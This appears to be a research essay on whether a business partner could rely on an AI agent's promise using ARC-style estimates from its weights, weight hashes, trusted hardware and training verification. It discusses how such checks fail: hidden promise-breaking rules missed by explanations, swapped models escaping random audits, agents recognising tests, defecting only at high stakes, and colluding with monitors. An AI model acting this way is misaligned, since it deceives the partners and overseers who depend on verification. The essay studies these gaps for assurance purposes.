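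If l is a billion, the threshold is about one in a billion. To check this by sampling, the supplier would need three billion realistic rehearsals of a collapse, which isn't feasible, but an explanation of the network's behavior might help.

The parties can also change the threshold. If the manufacturer puts down a deposit of 900 that the supplier keeps after a breach, the supplier's loss falls from 999 to 99. The acceptable probability of a breach then rises to one in 100, so 300 clean trials are enough.

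A threat can work with much less assurance that the agent will follow through. Suppose the target loses 1 by giving in, which ends the danger, and would lose 1,000 if the threat were carried out. The target does better by ignoring the threat only if the chance that the agent carries it out is below one in 1,000. The agent therefore needs to show very little, because the target would need strong evidence that the threat is empty to justify ignoring it.

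An estimate of p would have to meet five demands to be useful to the supplier. It needs a precise definition of breach and a distribution of situations that includes the one that matters. It has to be valid for a single decision, and its conclusion has to still hold if further structure is discovered. The supplier also needs to know that the analysed weights are the weights of the system that will act.

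### What counts as a breach?

The breach detector can easily recognise a missing payment, but it also has to classify cases where the agent pays late, disputes the quality of the goods, or finds a clause that releases it from paying. The estimate will leave out any dishonest move the detector misses.

Mike Winer of ARC describes a similar gap in ARC's own plan, which needs a mathematically well-defined function to score a model's outputs or their effects on the world. He considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. A single promise covers much less than good behaviour in general, so a breach detector may be easier to write.

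However, if a few lines of code can recognise a breach, equally simple code can often enforce the promise. The manufacturer could put the money in an account that pays out on delivery, so the supplier wouldn't need to know anything about the agent's weights. An estimate would add most for promises that take judgement to keep, such as sharing parts fairly during a shortage, but those are also the hardest to define.

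### Which situations does the estimate cover?

The supplier can learn little about collapses from an average over all the agent's work. Suppose one request in a million arrives during a collapse, and the agent breaks its promise on one request in a billion overall. It could still break its promise on one in 1,000 of the requests that arrive during a collapse. In general, if a situation has probability s and the overall breach rate is r, the breach rate within that situation can be as high as r/s.

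The supplier should therefore ask for an average over collapses alone. For that, somebody would have to describe what collapses look like to the agent, including kinds of collapse that have never happened.

This is harder when the agent has an opponent. A rival who wants the supplier to fail could send the agent forged news or a fake order to stop payment. If one possible message in a million makes the agent default, the average default rate across messages is reassuringly low, but a rival who finds that message succeeds every time. ARC expects an estimator based on an understanding of a network's structure to work well on questions about the network only "so long as those questions are not adversarially selected". Estimating how often a particular red team would succeed is a partial solution, but the supplier would have to assume that real opponents are no better than the red team at finding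 such messages.

### One decision, one model

When a collapse comes, the agent will receive one particular set of inputs and will either pay or not. If the supplier knew those inputs in advance, it could run the network on them. A breach probability of 0.1% reflects the supplier's uncertainty about which inputs the agent will receive. It is a reasonable basis for a single decision, as long as the supplier knows nothing that distinguishes the actual collapse from the others included in the average.

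The accuracy of the estimate is a separate problem. Under ARC's train-and-explain conjecture, estimates would be accurate on average over contexts and training runs, but the supplier is dealing with one model that somebody chose. Suppose that in one training run out of 1,000, the explanation misses a tendency to break promises. A manufacturer who wanted such a model could train 1,000 models, with a 63% chance of getting at least one. If the explaining algorithm had access to the whole search, it could account for the selection, but the manufacturer could choose to give it only the selected run.

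### What if somebody finds more structure?

An explanation that supports a low estimate today may look incomplete next year. By then the supplier has built the production line.

Let q be the probability that the explanation misses a mechanism such as "don't pay after a collapse". Such a mechanism makes breach certain whenever the promise comes due, so the supplier's real risk is about q plus the estimated probability. With l = 999, the supplier would need to be more than 99.9% sure that no such mechanism exists, however low the estimate is. The same reasoning limits how far a heuristic estimate can support claims about worst cases, but here it matters at ordinary stakes.

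The supplier can reduce the damage by building in stages. It could also offer a reward to anyone who finds structure that raises the estimate. If capable people searched hard and found nothing, that would lower q, though nobody knows how to calculate by how much.

### Are these the weights that will act?

An estimate about one set of weights is useless if a different set makes the decision. A developer can partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, which acts as a fingerprint without revealing them. Any later change to the weights would change the hash.

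*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system in which a provider publishes such a hash and is then audited at random to check whether it is serving that model. The logging takes only about a kilobyte per token. Random audits work well against a provider that cheats regularly, but a committed choice may happen only once. If the audits covered 1% of requests, a single substitution on the day of the collapse would have a 99% chance of going unaudited.

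*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a method better suited to a single decision. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement about the software it runs. The environment runs a model only if its hash matches that of the audited model, and the signed statement links the model, the audit result, the request and the response. The audit result could in principle be an estimate by G.

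Companies don't yet routinely offer this, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service. It still rates the technology as near-term, because the hardware is already in production and a rule requiring it within two or three years would be realistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cautions that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

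Matching hashes show only that the weights are the same. The manufacturer might give the agent new instructions, connect it to different tools, or cancel its payment afterwards. The promise has to bind whoever controls the money, and an analysis of the network can't establish that it does.

### Why the supplier can't check the explanation

The supplier could check a proof without trusting the manufacturer. With an ARC explanation, G may have to trust whoever watched the training, for example when they say that a network is an outlier picked from many random ones. A dishonest observer could say the same about a network that wasn't picked that way.

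If explanations had to be checkable, ARC would have to multiply G's running time by the number of weights, as a small example shows. Suppose 1,000 bits determine a network's weights, and each setting of those bits gives an unrelated random function that outputs 0 or 1. G has to match the accuracy of 10,000 random runs, whose typical error is 0.005. Almost every setting has an average output near 0.5, but the most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings will be about 37 standard deviations from 0.5.

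- If there are ten million possible inputs, 37 standard deviations come to about 0.006. G can answer 0.5 and do about as well as sampling, even for the most extreme network.
- With more inputs, chance averages lie even closer to 0.5, so the same answer is safer.
- With fewer inputs, 0.5 may be too far off, and G has to run the network on all of them. That takes up to ten million runs, which is 1,000 times as many as sampling uses.

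For a network with a trillion weights, an estimate that should take as long as 10,000 runs would take as long as 10¹⁶ runs, which is more than 300 years at a million runs a second.

Some explanations would be easier to check. In one approach ARC has outlined, the explanation is a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the network's weights. G would run the program and reject it unless it produced exactly those weights. G would then make its estimate on the assumption that the program has no further structure.

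An incomplete explanation of the weights would pass. Suppose a network's weights contain a pattern of copied units and also a hidden rule for breaking promises. The manufacturer could submit a program that uses the copying to save space and lists all the other weights one by one, as though they were random. The program would rebuild the network perfectly, but G would treat the hidden rule as noise. To catch this, the supplier would have to know that no shorter program exists, which is generally impossible to prove. So the supplier would still depend on someone who had watched the training and reported everything.

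### Could somebody else watch the training?

The obvious remedy is to have a neutral observer run the explaining algorithm while the manufacturer trains the model. The observer would need the random seed, the training data and the weights at every step, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Yonadav Shavit's proposal for a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order", and most of the verification methods they survey need years of research before they can be used.

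The trainer could also record the training so that others can check it later. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer commits to checkpoints by publishing a hash before a random draw decides which segments a verifier will re-run, so the trainer can't prepare only those segments.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a faster system and tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of updates. In their main tests of larger models, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system. It caught nearly all insertions, deletions and substitutions of training data that were large enough to poison a model and spread evenly through training. A few concentrated changes would be harder to catch. If replay were the only safeguard, a single forged update would go undetected 99%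 of the time, while the chance of 500 forged updates all going undetected would be 0.7%.

The fast version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a trainer prove that the computation was correct without revealing it, could avoid such assumptions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Shavit considered these proofs too inefficient at this scale, but Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

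These systems certify how a developer produced the weights, not what the weights will do. They could still support ARC's approach, because Liu and Sharma's method works for any self-contained rule that updates a model's parameters. If ARC had an algorithm that updated an explanation of the network at each training step, the same kind of record could perhaps certify the explanation too. The supplier would then know that the manufacturer had run the agreed algorithm honestly. But ARC has no such algorithm for ordinary networks.

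Two other designs cover activity outside the main training run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check later fine-tuning and the model's answers against a hashed starting model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could use these records to look for undeclared work, such as the manufacturer's 999 other training runs.

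### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a simpler version of the supplier's problem, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that cooperation can be stable even if the players meet only once, provided they act through programs that can read each other's text. Each player submits the program "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, otherwise defect", and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so neither gains by switching. The comparison requires no understanding of either program, but it rejects a program that behaves identically if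 its text has one extra space.

Later programs base their choice on how the other program will behave. Some simulate it, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes how two such programs avoid simulating each other forever. Each one has a small probability of acting without simulating anything, so the chain eventually ends. Other programs cooperate only if they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate with them. Two of these cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, by a result in logic called Löb's theorem. No opponent can exploit them, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector will cooperate.

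All these methods assume exact access to the other program, but the supplier would have only an estimate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies something close to that case. Each program receives a probability distribution over which program its opponent might be. It cooperates if the total probability of programs it would cooperate with is at least α, a caution threshold. Such a program can be wrong about its opponent, so others can exploit it.

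They tested a library of eight simple programs and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. With α = 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, an equilibrium with full cooperation existed at a transparency of 0.48 but not at 0.47, and every simulated population reached it at 0.48. With α = 1, full cooperation required complete transparency.

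The supplier's threshold corresponds to α = l/(g + l), which is 0.999 when g is 1 and l is 999. This is close to the cautious end of the range, where the toy programs needed all or nearly all of the information. The comparison is only suggestive, because Duclaux and colleagues tested no value between 0.9 and 1, and eight small programs are a poor model of a neural network.

Their theorem about undetectable deviations is more general. Suppose a player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. Then, in any equilibrium where neither program acts at random, that player's program will do whatever is best for the player, given the other's action. For the supplier, this means an estimate is useful only if the manufacturer can't make the agent more likely to break its promise without also raising the estimate. Ordinary tests fail this requirement if a model can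 recognise them, as Duclaux and colleagues point out. An estimate from the weights would also fail if the manufacturer could hide a rule from the explanation.

Language models can also read programs without proving anything about them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a benchmark of reasoning about such code. But those programs were short, and nobody can read a large network's weights that way.

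### Does a noisy view destroy the value of a commitment?

A player who moves first often benefits from committing to an action. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) concluded that this advantage disappears completely if the second player's view of the action is even slightly noisy.

The argument also applies to the supplier. If the supplier is certain that the manufacturer has chosen a reliable agent, it will dismiss a bad estimate as an error. But then the manufacturer can safely choose an unreliable agent, so the supplier's certainty was unjustified. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds a similar problem when observation is accurate but has a small cost. A supplier that is sure of the manufacturer's choice won't pay to check it, and then the manufacturer has no reason to choose a reliable agent.

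An imperfect estimate can still support a commitment, provided the supplier would really walk away after a bad estimate. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's result depends on excluding randomised strategies. If the players can randomise, there is also an equilibrium that preserves nearly all the advantage of committing when the noise is small. In that equilibrium, the supplier stays slightly unsure what the manufacturer chose, so a bad estimate still affects its decision. An experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* didn't support Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

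### What if the agent reacts to the estimate?

Analysing an agent's weights doesn't alert it the way a staged test might. But the agent can often infer the result, because the supplier builds the production line only if the estimate is good.

The estimate can become circular if the agent's choice depends on it. Suppose an agent pays exactly when the supplier's estimate of its chance of paying is at least 90%. Estimates of 100% and 0% would both be correct. If the agent instead pays exactly when the estimate is below 50%, every estimate will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

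One solution is to treat the announced estimate as another input. G would calculate the agent's chance of paying for each possible announcement and look for an estimate that stays correct after the agent has seen it. If the chance changes smoothly with the announcement, at least one such estimate exists. There may be several, and the parties would have to agree on one. For programs that search for proofs, Löb's theorem resolves this choice in favour of cooperation. ARC has published no comparable result for G.

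Some agents might keep their promises only to partners who can inspect them. A supplier that can inspect the agent needn't worry about this, as long as it will still have access when the promise comes due.

Better assurance isn't always desirable, either. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in their model as collusion, for instance between an AI system and the system meant to monitor it. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that credible commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

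### How much could a partner rely on it?

People already make ordinary deals on evidence that might be wrong, and the supplier doesn't need certainty either. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent would default in a collapse. Relying on the promise is then worthwhile if l is at most 9 times g. Suppose also that an estimator clears 95% of reliable agents and only 10% of unreliable ones. If it clears this agent, the chance of default falls to about 1.2%, and the supplier can accept a loss of up to 85 times g. An estimator this crude would fall far short of a certificate, but it would make many more deals worthwhile. It could also provide evidence about collapses that nobody can stage, and the supplier could combine that evidence with a deposit and the agent's past record.

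The case against relying on such an estimate is strongest when the stakes are highest. The supplier's total risk includes the estimated probability of breach and the chances that the breach detector misses something, that an opponent finds an unexpected input, that the explanation is incomplete or dishonest, and that the weights making the decision aren't the ones analyzed. If these other chances add up to 1%, the supplier shouldn't risk more than 99 times g, whether the estimate is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. If l is a billion times g, the total risk would have to stay below one in a billion. Nobody can currently justify that much confidence in a chip or an auditor, let alone in an explanation that is still open to revision.

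High stakes also make each of these problems worse. They give opponents more reason to search for a damaging input and the manufacturer more reason to hide something. An agent that intends to break only one promise would presumably wait until the stakes were high.

The favourable case assumes that ARC can build a working estimator for trained networks, which it hasn't done. The objection about high stakes would hold even if ARC succeeded, because a better estimate wouldn't remove the other sources of risk. A proof about the weights would remove more of them, but the supplier would still need to know that the proof used the right definition of breach and that the manufacturer hadn't replaced the agent.
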